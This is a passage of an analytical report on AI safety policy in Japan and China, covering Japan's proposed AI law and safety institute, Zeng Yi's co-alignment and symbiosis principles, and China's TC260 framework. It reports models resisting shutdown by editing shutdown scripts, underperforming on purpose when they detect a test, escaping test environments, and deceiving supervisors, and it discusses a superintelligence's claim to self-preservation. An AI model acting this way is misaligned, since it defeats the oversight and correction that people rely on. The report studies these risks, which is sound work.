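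The Hiroshima process has so far had its clearest effect on Japan's own AI Promotion Act, which requires the government to issue guidelines in line with the process. In November 2026 Anthropic's Japanese branch asked the government to count reports made under the process towards any future legal duty to report, so that one report could satisfy several countries.

### Penalties return

By then the government was reconsidering its light rules. It revised its first Basic Plan only six months after adopting it, and Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) linked the revision to rapid progress in AI and the risk of cyberattacks, with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos in mind. On 10 July, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi promised to review the AI Promotion Act so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office (2026) in *人工知能戦略本部*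 ("Artificial Intelligence Strategy Headquarters"). The cabinet approved the new plan four days later, as MLex (2026) reported in *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan*.

The working group on the Act first met in late October and had an outline by 18 November. Under its proposal, providers of very capable models would be legally required to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could demand information, recommend changes and, if a company refused, issue orders. The rules would also apply to foreign companies once enough people in Japan used their services.

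The penalties would be "indirect", meaning that a company would risk one only if it failed to report or defied the government. Building a dangerous model or neglecting its safeguards would not in itself break the law. The group still calls it inappropriate to regulate AI development and use as such. It has not said how large the penalties would be or how capable a model must be to fall under the law. The EU and California use thresholds based on the amount of computation used in training.

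Six companies gave the group their views. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that Anthropic called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding duties for the most advanced developers, including a risk report every six months. Google asked the government not to impose duties that companies must meet before releasing a model. The outline is compatible with both positions because the group has not yet defined the safety measures.

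The proposed law would cover the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear materials. It would also cover AI that causes serious disruption by behaving unexpectedly. This second category is the closest the government has come to legislating on loss of control, though it could also include simple malfunctions.

The voluntary guidance is moving in the same direction. *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版* ("Updated AI business guidelines next March"), also from Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), describes a plan to add measures for AI agents and robots by March 2027. Developers, providers and users would each have to consider how to give a system as few permissions as possible and how to stop it when something goes wrong. Yamakawa expects ordinary control measures like these to fail against a superintelligence.

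### A safety institute that mostly wrote guides

The Japan AI Safety Institute, which opened in February 2024, is responsible for testing powerful models so that the government can judge them. It is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. Thirteen ministries and agencies take part, from defence to agriculture, along with five public research bodies. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group SOMPO.

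According to slides that the Cabinet Office prepared in April 2026, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* ("Directions for strengthening AISI: draft"), the institute had 31 staff, some of whom also worked elsewhere. Its British counterpart had more than 200, including 90 specialists. The Japanese institute had received ¥380 million in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024, while Britain's had started with £100 million, or about ¥20 billion.

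The institute has mainly written guides for companies. One lists what to look for when evaluating an AI system, and another explains red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points. It has also published handbooks on data quality and on responding to incidents. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum with Anthropic on sharing evaluation methods, and it leads work on joint testing in the international network of safety institutes.

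The Cabinet Office wrote that the institute lacked the staff and equipment to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself. Other organizations did some of the work that carried its name. For example, the National Institute of Informatics produced a dataset for making Japanese-language models safer, and contractors such as NEC built a tool that automatically checks for harmful output. Nobody at the institute was examining models for hidden backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer users' beliefs.

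In its first AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025, the government had already called for doubling the institute's staff immediately and named the British institute as the benchmark. Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 people. A supplementary budget provided ¥8.8 billion, about 23 times the earlier sum, for work that includes evaluation tools, guidelines for AI agents and research on the safety of robots that work with people. LDP lawmakers also wanted the institute to be free to pay experts more than civil servants earn.

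Officials planned to hire more slowly than these orders suggest. Their roadmap called for 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, half of Takaichi's target. The institute would first build a testing environment and then evaluate models for risks such as chemical and biological weapons, deepfakes and copyright infringement. The same roadmap includes the deployment of artificial general intelligence, so if officials are right, the institute would face its hardest task while it was still growing.

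It is unclear whether the institute has tested a frontier model (one of the most capable available) since April. In its November outline, the working group on the Act said that the institute evaluates AI models for safety, but gave no details. Esa Koskinen, a volunteer director of the community group AI Safety Tokyo, found in 2026 that the institute had published no evaluations of frontier models. It may have run tests without publishing the results, as other institutes sometimes do.

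### A small community outside government

Independent AI safety work in Japan depends largely on volunteers. People interested in the subject began meeting in 2018, and the meetings became regular after AI Safety Tokyo started in January 2023. That year Araya and Conjecture held the Japan AI Alignment Conference. They had hoped for 30 to 40 participants and got 65, of whom 27 came from Japan, 21 came from the West and 17 joined online.

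Nearly all the Japanese participants who answered a survey said they had learned something about alignment, and most felt more concerned about it. But some found the ideas hard to follow because of the English and because the speakers assumed they knew concepts that were new to them. The organisers decided to use less technical language in future and to rework their introduction to the subject. Western participants got less out of the event, and one said it had not helped at all.

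Afterwards, participants opened an online discussion group that soon had nearly 150 members, and Araya hired a researcher to work on alignment full-time, but the organisers could not tell whether they had started a lasting conversation. When Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a research training programme in California, spoke to ALIGN the following year, MATS had no participants from Japan. His host at ALIGN, Ryuichi Maruyama, replied that few people in Japan were highly interested in alignment, and that ALIGN was about to start an introductory course in Japanese.

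ALIGN had about 100 active members in its online workspace in June 2024. Takahashi said then that the group wanted to make alignment a normal part of public discussion, research and policy in Japan within 18 months. In December 2025, when that period ended, the government ordered a much larger safety institute, but it cited trust, industrial competitiveness and security as its reasons. In 2026, Koskinen still described existential risk from AI as almost unheard of among Japanese politicians and the public.

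Koskinen counted about 80 AI safety events in Japan in the preceding year, but the community has lost its best-known international meeting. The Technical AI Safety Conference began in Tokyo, and its organiser, the Tokyo laboratory Noeon Research, moved it to Oxford in 2026. According to Koskinen, the conference had become good enough to attract interest in Oxford, and Tokyo lacked the funded organisations to keep it.

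He puts the community's funding gap at about $2.1 million. He estimates that this money would let Japanese groups employ about 35 researchers and 10 other staff in 2027. A mid-career researcher in Japan costs about $60,000 a year including overheads, compared with at least $105,000 for an entry-level one in the United States. People close to him had submitted 20 to 25 grant applications in 2026 and won only small sums to rent venues. He knows roughly a dozen people who came to Japan, worked on AI safety independently for around six months, and left the field when they found no funding.

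Koskinen acknowledges that he runs one of the groups that would benefit, so his estimates are not independent, although he spent about 120 hours on them and published the spreadsheet behind them. He compares the funding gap with the safety institute's budget of about $56 million, the ¥8.8 billion from the supplementary budget. The community is asking for less than 4% of that sum. However, the institute runs no grant programme, and other public money for safety research goes through schemes designed for companies and consortia. A non-profit such as ALIGN therefore gains little from the government's new spending on AI safety unless it wins a contract or its members take jobs at the institute.

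### "Symbiosis" in official documents

The government's Basic Plan describes "a society where humans and AI collaborate", using the word *kyōdō* (協働, "working together") where Yamakawa uses *kyōsei* (共生, "living together"). The difference matters because colleagues can divide up tasks while one of them remains in charge. In the second plan, the Cabinet Office wants people and AI to build trust "under an appropriate division of roles". It also wants developers to design control functions into AI models and the safety institute to help with technical controls such as guardrails. Yamakawa had used "guardrails" as an example of the Western approach he wanted to move beyond.

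*Kyōsei* (symbiosis) does appear in *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* ("Towards revising the AI Basic Plan"), which the Cabinet Office published in April 2026. The document includes a working group's discussion draft on the abilities people will need in an age of AI. In one sentence of background, the group noted that some people want to use AI to extend human bodies and minds, while others aim for symbiosis between humans and AI. The group endorsed neither view and did not discuss mutual alignment, a treaty with AIs or a gradual handover of power.

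Several of its members would probably have objected. The Cabinet Office recorded considerable support for the view that AI should not be recognised as a person. It also recorded a proposal to regulate treating AI as if it were human. Some argued that treating AI as a companion or partner in itself weakens human abilities. Another comment was that teenagers already think of AI as a friend or lover, even though they fear it more than older people do.

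The group built its draft around "human agency", which includes the ability to set one's own questions, judge AI output and take responsibility. Its members worried that people given a complete-looking answer will feel they did the thinking themselves. They also discussed the danger that a company will keep a person in an automated process only to have someone to blame. These worries are close to the "passive" loss of control that Yamakawa's circle plans for. The draft instead calls for people to exercise their abilities deliberately from early childhood, as they would a muscle, and to set aside time for learning offline. It leaves specific measures for later discussion.

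## Chinese researchers who want humans and AI to align with each other

Zeng Yi, one of the leading advocates of symbiosis with AI in China, works on brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He has helped write some of China's official documents on AI, and was a main author of the 2019 national governance principles, according to *Ethical Principles, Norms and Specifications*, a list from his research centre. Japanese researchers who write about symbiosis have had little visible influence on their country's official documents.

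Like Yamakawa, Zeng expects AI to overtake people. He thinks humans and machines will then need values that both helped shape, and he calls this co-alignment. Until then, he wants people to stay in control and use that control to build machines that care about others.

### From harmony to symbiosis

Zeng wrote his Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles in 2018. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) compared them with 26 other sets of principles from companies, governments and research groups by searching each set for keywords on ten topics. The harmonious principles touched on eight of the ten, though without much detail. Most of the sets did not deal with AI at or above human level, and most aimed only to benefit humans. The paper recommended a "more harmonious" design that would treat both people and future AI as "cognitive living systems". The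 survey was Zeng's project as a fellow of the Berggruen Institute's China Center from 2018 to 2020.

His next documents were more conventional. He led the drafting of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), which encourage continuous research into the risks of superintelligence. The national principles, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), mention harmony between humans and machines.

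By 2020 Zeng was describing a whole "human-AI symbiotic society". In his slides for a talk that year, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, he contrasted human-centred AI with a vision centred on the whole ecology, which is where his own work belongs. He gave Stanford and Japan as examples of the human-centred approach. That description fits the Japanese government but not Yamakawa.

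The slides also show that Zeng thought AI at the time lacked an understanding of what killing a person means. The example is the algorithms that Chinese delivery companies used to plan their riders' routes. If some riders could go faster, the system required the others to do so too and fined those who were late. Riders broke traffic rules to keep up, and some risked their lives. A stricter rule about delivery times would have helped the riders without giving the system the understanding Zeng thought it lacked.

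*Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (Zeng, Lu and Sun, 2023) gives the fullest account of what people and machines would owe each other. It classes today's AI as lifeless "machine intelligence" but defines two other kinds as living beings: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people in every cognitive ability, and superintelligence. The future society it describes has five core kinds of member: humans, AGI, superintelligence, humans with enhancements such as brain-computer interfaces, and digital humans such as uploaded minds. It also includes artificial animals and plants. The paper's 22 principles fall into three groups.

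| Who has the duties | Some of the duties |
| --- | --- |
| AGI and superintelligence (11 principles) | Match or surpass people in empathy and altruism; do not harm people or stand by while they come to harm; obey human laws; protect their own existence without endangering others |
| Humans (6 principles) | Do not treat AI in ways they would not want AI to treat them; respect its privacy unless it threatens human safety; check the beings they create; adapt the law |
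| Both (5 principles) | Respect each other's autonomy; make rules together; build trust through communication; protect the environment |

The duty of self-protection conflicts with the classic safety argument, in which a machine that tries to stay switched on is the danger. Zeng and his co-authors would allow a superintelligence to protect itself, but only within the law, and a legal decision could still end the existence of an AI that broke it. They also say that humans should not, for their own benefit, threaten the survival of superintelligences as a group, unless the group poses an extreme existential risk. People could therefore still shut these systems down, but would need a good reason.

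The principles also suggest that superintelligence could be kind. Zeng and his co-authors think it would probably surpass people in empathy and altruism, since it would surpass them in every cognitive ability. The orthogonality thesis gives a reason to doubt this, because an agent can read people's feelings very well and use that knowledge to harm them, as a good con artist does.

### Super Co-alignment, step by step

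Two years later, Zeng, Zhao and a larger group of colleagues, some of them at Peking University, made a more cautious case in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025). They no longer assumed that empathy comes with intelligence, and wanted engineers to build it in.

They start by explaining why one-way alignment, in which only the machine adjusts, would fail for a superintelligence. Besides the familiar problem of human feedback, they worry that in weak-to-strong generalization a strong model might deceive its weaker supervisor or lose any motive to keep learning from it. They also argue that a system that merely follows rules doesn't understand their purpose, so it may fail badly in situations nobody foresaw.

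Many English-language researchers would agree with most of this, but they would be less likely to accept the next claim, that there is "no reasonable logic" by which a superintelligence should or would keep conventional human values. Zeng and colleagues expect it to improve on those values and to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. The phrase "should and would" combines a prediction with a moral judgement. If a superintelligence did abandon human values, that alone would not make the change right or oblige people to accept it.

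The first half of their remedy is external oversight of a kind that could also appear in an English-language safety plan. Automated tools would test a system's values, explain where they differ from human values, and correct them, but people would make the final decision. The remedy also includes red lines that no system may cross and adjustable safeguards for AI at different stages of development.

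The second half, "intrinsic" alignment, builds up moral capacities in a fixed order. A system first needs a sense of self, which means perceiving its own body, accumulating experiences, recognising the effects of its actions and knowing what it can do. It can then develop theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel. It also needs affective empathy, which means sharing those feelings to some degree. Zeng and colleagues expect moral intuition to grow out of these capacities, followed by moral reasoning and then unprompted altruism. They model this on the philosopher Patricia Churchland's account, in which human morality began with mammals caring for their young and later spread to mates, kin and larger groups.

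The researchers recognize that deceiving people also requires theory of mind, and that language models can already work out how to give others false beliefs. They therefore want both oversight and AI that cares about people. Oversight would catch a system that used its understanding of people to manipulate them, and a system that cared about people would have some reason to accept oversight.

The researchers also believe alignment will last only if developers combine the two halves while AI is still controllable. They compare today's AI to a child who should learn empathy before growing strong.

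Finally, people would have to change, including by meeting the human duties in the symbiosis principles, such as respecting other forms of life and ending prejudice against other intelligences. In his undated slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng called this harder than aligning AI, because human minds evolve so slowly. One reason to try is that a superintelligence may learn how to treat weaker beings by watching how people treat them. Zeng used ants to make this point in a November 2025 lecture, described in Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*. He said that chatbots asked about people and ants tend to list ways to use ants, as medicine, jam or animal feed. He asked whether his listeners, who fear what a superintelligence might do to them, had ever thought of protecting ants.

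Zeng and colleagues apply the shared values only to AI that has reached human level, because less capable systems could not help to design them. People would raise AI first and negotiate with it later. Zeng and colleagues call for a superintelligence that "remains fundamentally human-centric", but also for a new value system in which humans may no longer be the only species at the top. They do not say whether humans would still make the final decision if the two sides disagreed about a new value. The superintelligence would be only an adviser if humans did, and even the red lines would be open to negotiation if they didn't. Zeng and colleagues do say that nothing can guarantee harmony, and that failure on either side would mean failure overall.

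### Confucian harmony and Wang Yangming

Zeng traces symbiosis to the Confucian idea of harmony, which he dates to about 500 BCE. His slides start with harmony in the self, the family and government, then extend it to different peoples and countries, and finally to humans and AI. He cites Japanese *wa* and the African philosophy of Ubuntu as related ideas.

Zeng's slogan "Be in Harmony, yet be different!" echoes a saying of Confucius that distinguishes harmony from sameness. A traditional comparison is with soup, which needs ingredients that taste different. This idea gives Zeng a reason to object to AI alignment as it is usually understood, because a machine that only copies human values adds nothing of its own. But somebody still has to decide which differences would be harmful. Classical Confucian harmony also relied on people keeping to unequal roles, such as parent and child. Zeng's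 picture of AI as a child fits that tradition well at first, but less well once AI is far more powerful than the humans who are supposed to be its parents.

He has also suggested ideals of character for AGI and superintelligence: the exemplary person (*junzi*) of Confucianism, the "true person" (*zhenren*) of Taoism and the awakened one of Buddhism. Engineers can't do much with these ideals directly, but they show that Zeng wants AI to have a good character, while many regulators would be satisfied with a list of prohibitions.

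He draws in more detail on Wang Yangming (1472–1529), a philosopher who summed up his thought in a "four-sentence teaching". In paraphrase, the mind in its original state is neither good nor evil. Good and evil appear when intentions form. Conscience knows one from the other. Moral practice means doing good and getting rid of evil.

Zeng and colleagues see the same sequence in the development of a language model. Before training, a model contains neither good nor evil, and training on human data puts both into it. Human feedback is then supposed to teach the model to tell them apart. They think this feedback cannot give a model a conscience, because knowing good from evil requires understanding, which requires thinking, which requires a self that thinks. They adapt Descartes to make this point, arguing that "I think, therefore I am" works but "you think, therefore you are" does not.

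The analogy fails at the third sentence because Wang thought moral knowledge was innate. In his view, people already have a conscience and need to clear away whatever obstructs it. A model has no such faculty, so engineers would have to supply one. Wang also taught the unity of knowledge and action, meaning that someone who truly knows the good will do it. If this held for machines, it would solve a large part of the alignment problem, but Zeng and colleagues cannot rely on it without showing that a machine can know the good in Wang's sense.

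Their claim that current AI doesn't really think also matters less for safety than it may seem, because Bostrom's argument requires only that an AI be good at planning. Zeng himself gave an example of this in the 2025 lecture, when he imagined an AI that is ordered to finish a huge calculation no matter what and eliminates humans to get their computers.

### The vat and the snowdrifts

Zeng's group has tried to build small versions of intrinsic alignment. One experiment, in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), turns a story that Chinese children learn into a simple grid world. In the story, Sima Guang, as a boy, sees another child fall into a large water vat and smashes the vat to save him. In the grid world, an agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for each step. It can smash the vats next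 to it, but it gets no reward for rescuing a person from a vat and no penalty for breaking an empty one.

The agent has to get its concern for others from somewhere else. The researchers gave it a number of made-up scoring systems, each of which assigns random points to what happens in the world. By moving around, the agent learns how well it could do from each position under each system. It then compares an action with doing nothing. If the action makes the agent's prospects worse on average, the researchers count that as damage. For empathy, the agent puts itself in the other person's place and makes the same comparison. Its total reward, apart from a scaling factor, is

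task reward − α × damage + β × benefit to the other,

where α and β are weights that the researchers choose.

The agent can also get stuck in a vat, so it learns that a trapped agent does badly under almost any scoring system. Freeing someone therefore looks valuable whatever that person wants. The measure resembles the empowerment that Hayashi and Takahashi studied in Japan, except that here an agent values keeping another's options open.

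In the four layouts with a trapped person, the trained agent rescued the person at least 99.5% of the time. An agent with only the task reward did so 98.7% of the time when the vat stood in its way, and at most 3.5% of the time when it did not. In one layout, the trained agent took a longer route to the trapped person because smashing the vat from the nearer side would also have broken an empty one. Both extra terms were necessary. The agent almost never saved anybody with only the damage penalty, and when it had only the empathy term, it broke nearly every vat in a layout where no one needed help.

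In one of the two layouts without a trapped person, 99% of the vats survived, but in the other only two thirds did. Tong and colleagues therefore overstate their results a little when they conclude that their method avoids needless damage in all six layouts.

The other experiment models the brain more closely. In *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024) built a network of artificial neurons that fire in pulses, with groups representing brain areas that handle perception, movement and emotion. An agent first learns that its own colour turns from green to red when it is in distress. When it later sees another agent turn red, its own distress neurons fire and suppress a simulated dopamine signal. The agent can raise the signal again by helping, but this takes extra steps on the way to its own goal, which is worth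 10 points.

The researchers could adjust how strongly the distress neurons fired. At 95% of full strength, the trained agent helped in every episode. At 70%, it helped in five to nine episodes out of ten, and at 20% or less it never helped. They also put three agents in a field with ten snowdrifts. Every agent gains 6 points when a drift is cleared, but the one that clears it loses 4, so each agent scores higher if another does the work. Fully empathetic agents cleared about 8.5 drifts on average, compared with 4.3 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 6.7 for the best rival method. An agent at 75% cleared fewer drifts when its partner was fully empathetic, because it could leave the work to the partner.

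Zhao and colleagues also tested whether an empathetic agent could be exploited. They introduced another agent that faked distress half the time. Over ten trials, the empathetic agent was fooled 63 times and reached its own goal in only four. When they made it check whether the other agent's surroundings were really dangerous, it was no longer fooled, though they acknowledge that this deception was easy to detect. Kong, Huang and colleagues, at another Beijing institute, approached the same weakness differently in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024). Their agents adjust their generosity to the relationships they have learned to expect with others.

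In the last demonstration, a blue robot learned to associate having its arm forcibly bent with pain. When a person bent a red robot's arm, the blue one called out "Stop it!" The researchers fed the red robot's joint signals directly into the blue robot's perception neurons, so it did not recognise the injury by sight.

The experiments show that a machine can put another's welfare ahead of its task without a specific reward for each good deed, but they offer limited support for claims about superintelligence. The researchers still wrote the formula that made others' welfare count, and they set its weight. The model with the dopamine signal has about 16,000 parameters, and neither agent could tamper with its own motives. Artificial empathy can also have the old problem of a goal that is a poor proxy for the real one. An agent that feels better when another turns green has a reason to help,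 but a more inventive agent might paint the other green instead.

Super Co-alignment depends on the claim that empathy learned early will survive as a system becomes more capable. Neither experiment tests this, because neither agent does become more capable. A better test would train empathy into a modest system, make it far more capable, and check whether it treats others differently when helping them requires a large sacrifice. Both groups call their work preliminary. Tong and colleagues add that their mechanism does not depend on the agent understanding human morality, although Zeng had criticized human feedback for lacking understanding.

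Other researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences are interested in how people relate to AI. Gu (2025) describes a "Human–AI Empathy Loop", in which people respond with more empathy to AI that expresses empathy towards them. This could make people kinder to machines, as Zeng hopes, but also easier to manipulate, since a system may express empathy without having any.

### Value symbiosis

Xia Yonghong, who works on the philosophy of cognitive science at Beijing Normal University, argues for a similar goal on different grounds. In *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Xia (2025) proposed moving from value alignment to "value symbiosis" (*jiazhi gongsheng*). He thinks the alignment debate confuses two problems. Today's AI may fail to do what people want because it is not intelligent enough to understand what they mean, while a superintelligence may understand perfectly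 well but prefer its own aims.

Xia puts Bostrom's paperclip machine in the first group. Anyone who asks for as many paperclips as possible also means that nobody should turn the food supply into them. A person who missed this would seem tactless rather than too clever. He argues that AI lacks this kind of common sense because so much of it is unwritten skill, such as knowing how far to stand from a stranger in a lift.

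He thinks a machine would need a vulnerable body to acquire it. Living things have to keep themselves going, so some things are good or bad for them, and this is how they know what is relevant. But a machine with needs would also develop its own values, which might be hostile to people, so solving the first problem would create the second. Xia submitted the paper in March 2024, and language models have since become much better at acting on unstated intentions without having bodies, so the first part of his argument is weaker now. The second part doesn't depend on the first, because machines might come to have their own aims in some other way.

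He proposes two principles for dealing with machines that have their own values. The first is mutual benefit, in which each side's flourishing helps the other flourish. Designers could give machines a separate niche, for example by making them prefer sandy deserts to the sunny plains that people like, or by giving them the bricklaying and leaving poetry and philosophy to humans. They could also make the two sides' skills complementary, for example by having machines process data while people produce the electricity that machines run on.

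Xia includes the second principle, mutual recognition, because people also fight over things that bring no material gain, such as religion. Xia draws on the philosophers Axel Honneth, who saw many conflicts as struggles for recognition, and Charles Taylor, who defended a politics that respects differences between groups. Humans and machines would have to value each other for their own sake, not only for their usefulness. They could do this only if they had some common world of experience and norms. Xia calls this "trans-subjectivity", a term from the Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang, who used it for understanding between cultures.

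The first principle implicitly requires a good deal of human control. Xia says people must not let a superintelligence master the production of every resource or become a more general intelligence than humans are, because it might then stop needing them. A machine that met this condition would hardly be a superintelligence, and people would also have to keep it from learning to do things like run a power station. The second principle is even harder to enforce, since recognition means little if people get it by controlling the machine's electricity.

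Xia wants many local sets of machine and human values, whereas Zeng looks for values that everyone can share. Xia also advocates symbiosis less strongly than Zeng does. He declines to choose between alignment and symbiosis because he thinks they suit different levels of technology, and he warns that successful symbiosis could bring new risks, such as people letting their own abilities decay.

### Where Zeng and Yamakawa part ways

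Zeng and Yamakawa both came to safety from brain-inspired AI, would give advanced AI its own moral standing, and reject a future in which only the machine adapts. But Yamakawa plans for the failure of control, while Zeng demands "No Giving Up of Meaningful and Sufficient Human Control" on one slide. Zeng's framework reserves the final decision to people and, unlike the plan for Yamakawa's immune system, sets no date for a handover.

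Zeng's red lines apply to people as well as to AI. In the same slides, he asks whether human control could bring catastrophe, and gives the example of an American experiment in which one person steered three simulated aircraft through a brain implant. Yamakawa had a similar worry early on but later looked to friendly AIs for help, whereas Zeng would limit what people may do with AI.

Zeng also differs from Yamakawa in relying on the character of each AI system, rather than on many AIs keeping each other in check. Its makers have to form that character before the system becomes too powerful for them to control. If AI escapes human control before anyone has built a working conscience, co-alignment has little to offer, and people would be in the situation that Yamakawa's field was set up to study.

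## How the Chinese state and its advisers try to keep AI under human control

China's leaders want AI to spread quickly through the economy and to stay under human control permanently. Unlike Zeng Yi, they have announced no later stage in which people and AI would work out shared values together.

President Xi Jinping gave the most authoritative statement of this position on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he said AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity", a description that both Zeng and Yamakawa reject for a superintelligence. He wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control", and near the end he asked for measures "to forestall loss of control". But he dealt with development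 first, encouraging open source and the use of AI in old and new industries. He compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability".

Xi's speech contained his first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI specifically, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. She doubted that it showed concern about alignment as safety researchers understand it. Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", by which they may mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony*, includes the sentence about human control but omits the one about preventing its loss, so officials may not have considered the second a main point.

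Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a larger change. She said that when Chinese models lagged behind American ones, decision-makers thought regulating applications was enough, and leaders left safety to the end of their speeches. Now that the models are close to the frontier, she said, China has more reason to show other countries that it shares their worries. She left open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

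It also matters who controls the AI. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, remarked that AI that escaped human control would also escape the Communist Party's control. In that classic scenario, the difference between party and public control matters little, because nobody can switch the system off. But a system that obeyed officials perfectly would satisfy Xi's formula even if the people affected by its decisions had no say over it.

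### Three versions of a framework

The fullest official account of AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards committee, has published a new version every September since 2024. The committee works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful regulator of the internet and AI. Universities, research laboratories and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the second version. Xinhua (2026), in *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released"), reported that a similar mix of state bodies, research institutes and companies contributed to the third.

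The first version of China's AI safety governance framework took a "people-centered approach", according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024). Concordia AI noted in *AI Safety in China #17* that the framework included frontier risks, meaning severe dangers from the most advanced models. One was that future AI might gather resources, copy itself and try to take control from people.

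The 2025 version of the framework added preventing loss of control at the top of a new list of principles for trustworthy AI, with humans to "retain the final decision-making authority" at critical stages. It also suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an explanation of the framework, thought its treatment of extreme risks was among the most important changes because it brought existential risks into policy.

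By 2026 the drafters were describing events as well as possibilities. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), they cite industry reports of three kinds of behaviour:

- Some models refused to stop when users told them to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown script.
- Some noticed that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.
- Some broke out of their test environment and into real external systems to improve their scores.

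The drafters explain that a model may break rules and acquire permissions or resources without authorisation to complete its task. This is the second step of the classic argument, and the examples resemble the laboratory results that Bengio and colleagues collected. The drafters add in the preface that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people should watch whether the pace and direction of this improvement will exceed what humans can foresee and control. TC260 and many English-language safety researchers now have fairly similar views of the facts.

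Xi's speech also influenced the third version. The drafters say they are trying to answer four "questions of the times", evidently the four Xi asked in Shanghai, starting with how to get along with thinking machines. They also repeat his sentence about laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response almost word for word. The framework came only two months after the speech, so a phrase from the top leadership can quickly reach the people who write standards. The passages about models that resist shutdown have no counterpart in the speech and are much more useful to an engineer.

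TC260 also shares Xi's priorities. In one sentence, it gives development and safety equal weight, calls innovation the "first priority", and makes preventing risk both the starting point and the goal, so an official could cite that sentence to support almost any decision.

The first version warned that people without expertise could misuse AI to make weapons. The second warned that terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI systems that look up documents while answering. One proposed remedy was to keep sensitive material out of training data, but this does little to stop a model from looking it up later. The third version has more on cyberattacks. An attacker can now give orders in ordinary language, and the third version also warns that an agent with a legitimate task may decide by itself to attack a network. In that case, misuse and loss of control are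 hard to tell apart because nobody intended the attack.

Open models are the most awkward subject for the drafters, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best systems and Xi has just praised open source. According to Sheehan and Singer, the 2025 version contained China's first authoritative discussion of the risks. A fault in an open base model can spread to everything built on it, and criminals can use the model to train malicious versions. The drafters proposed only that assessment of such faults "should be strengthened", which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. In the 2026 version, the drafters say that users of open models can remove the safeguards and that nobody can update every copy. They also criticise closed models, because outsiders cannot easily check the safeguards and users cannot adjust them.

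The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese developers also defend openness on the grounds that cybersecurity teams can inspect and modify open models and use them for defence. This argument is reasonable for cyberattacks but doesn't address loss of control. A circuit breaker works only if somebody can reach the system, and a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. If China's best open models became capable enough to resist their users, keeping them "always under human control" would depend on every user. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, law scholars at Tongji University, have pointed out that China has no adequate way to assess open models or track how they spread. They proposed a permanent centre to do this, with stricter treatment for models that would be dangerous if misused.

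None of the framework's three versions is binding, but it shapes standards. The second version introduced a way to grade risks by how intelligent a system is, what it is used for and how widely it is used. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the five grades, from low to extremely serious. An agent that helped to run a power grid would presumably rank above a chatbot that recommended films, even if both were built on the same model. Ten days after publishing this scheme, TC260 invited organisations to help turn it into a formal standard.

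### A lower ranking for loss of control

Another state body gave loss of control less urgency. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the industry ministry that helps to set AI standards and tests models. In November 2025, two months after the second framework, it published a 58-page report that ranked risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved. Concordia AI, in *AI Safety in China #24*, described the ranking:

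| Priority | Risks | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | Harms already present in current systems | Severe and likely |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Less severe, but likely, with mature technology |
| Medium to low | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence | Very severe, but unlikely soon, with immature technology |
| Low | For example, risks from applications still at the proof-of-concept stage | Limited reach |

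CAICT recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control, but it counted immature technology as a reason to give the risk lower priority. An agency with limited staff has to rank risks, but this reasoning neglects how long defences take to develop. If a defence takes five years to develop and the danger may be three years away, work on the defence is urgent even though the danger is unlikely this year. CAICT's estimate of likelihood also soon looked too low. Ten months later, TC260 cited models that had broken into real systems. Those models were not the general intelligence CAICT had in mind, and people could still stop them, but they behaved in ways CAICT had not expected for some time.

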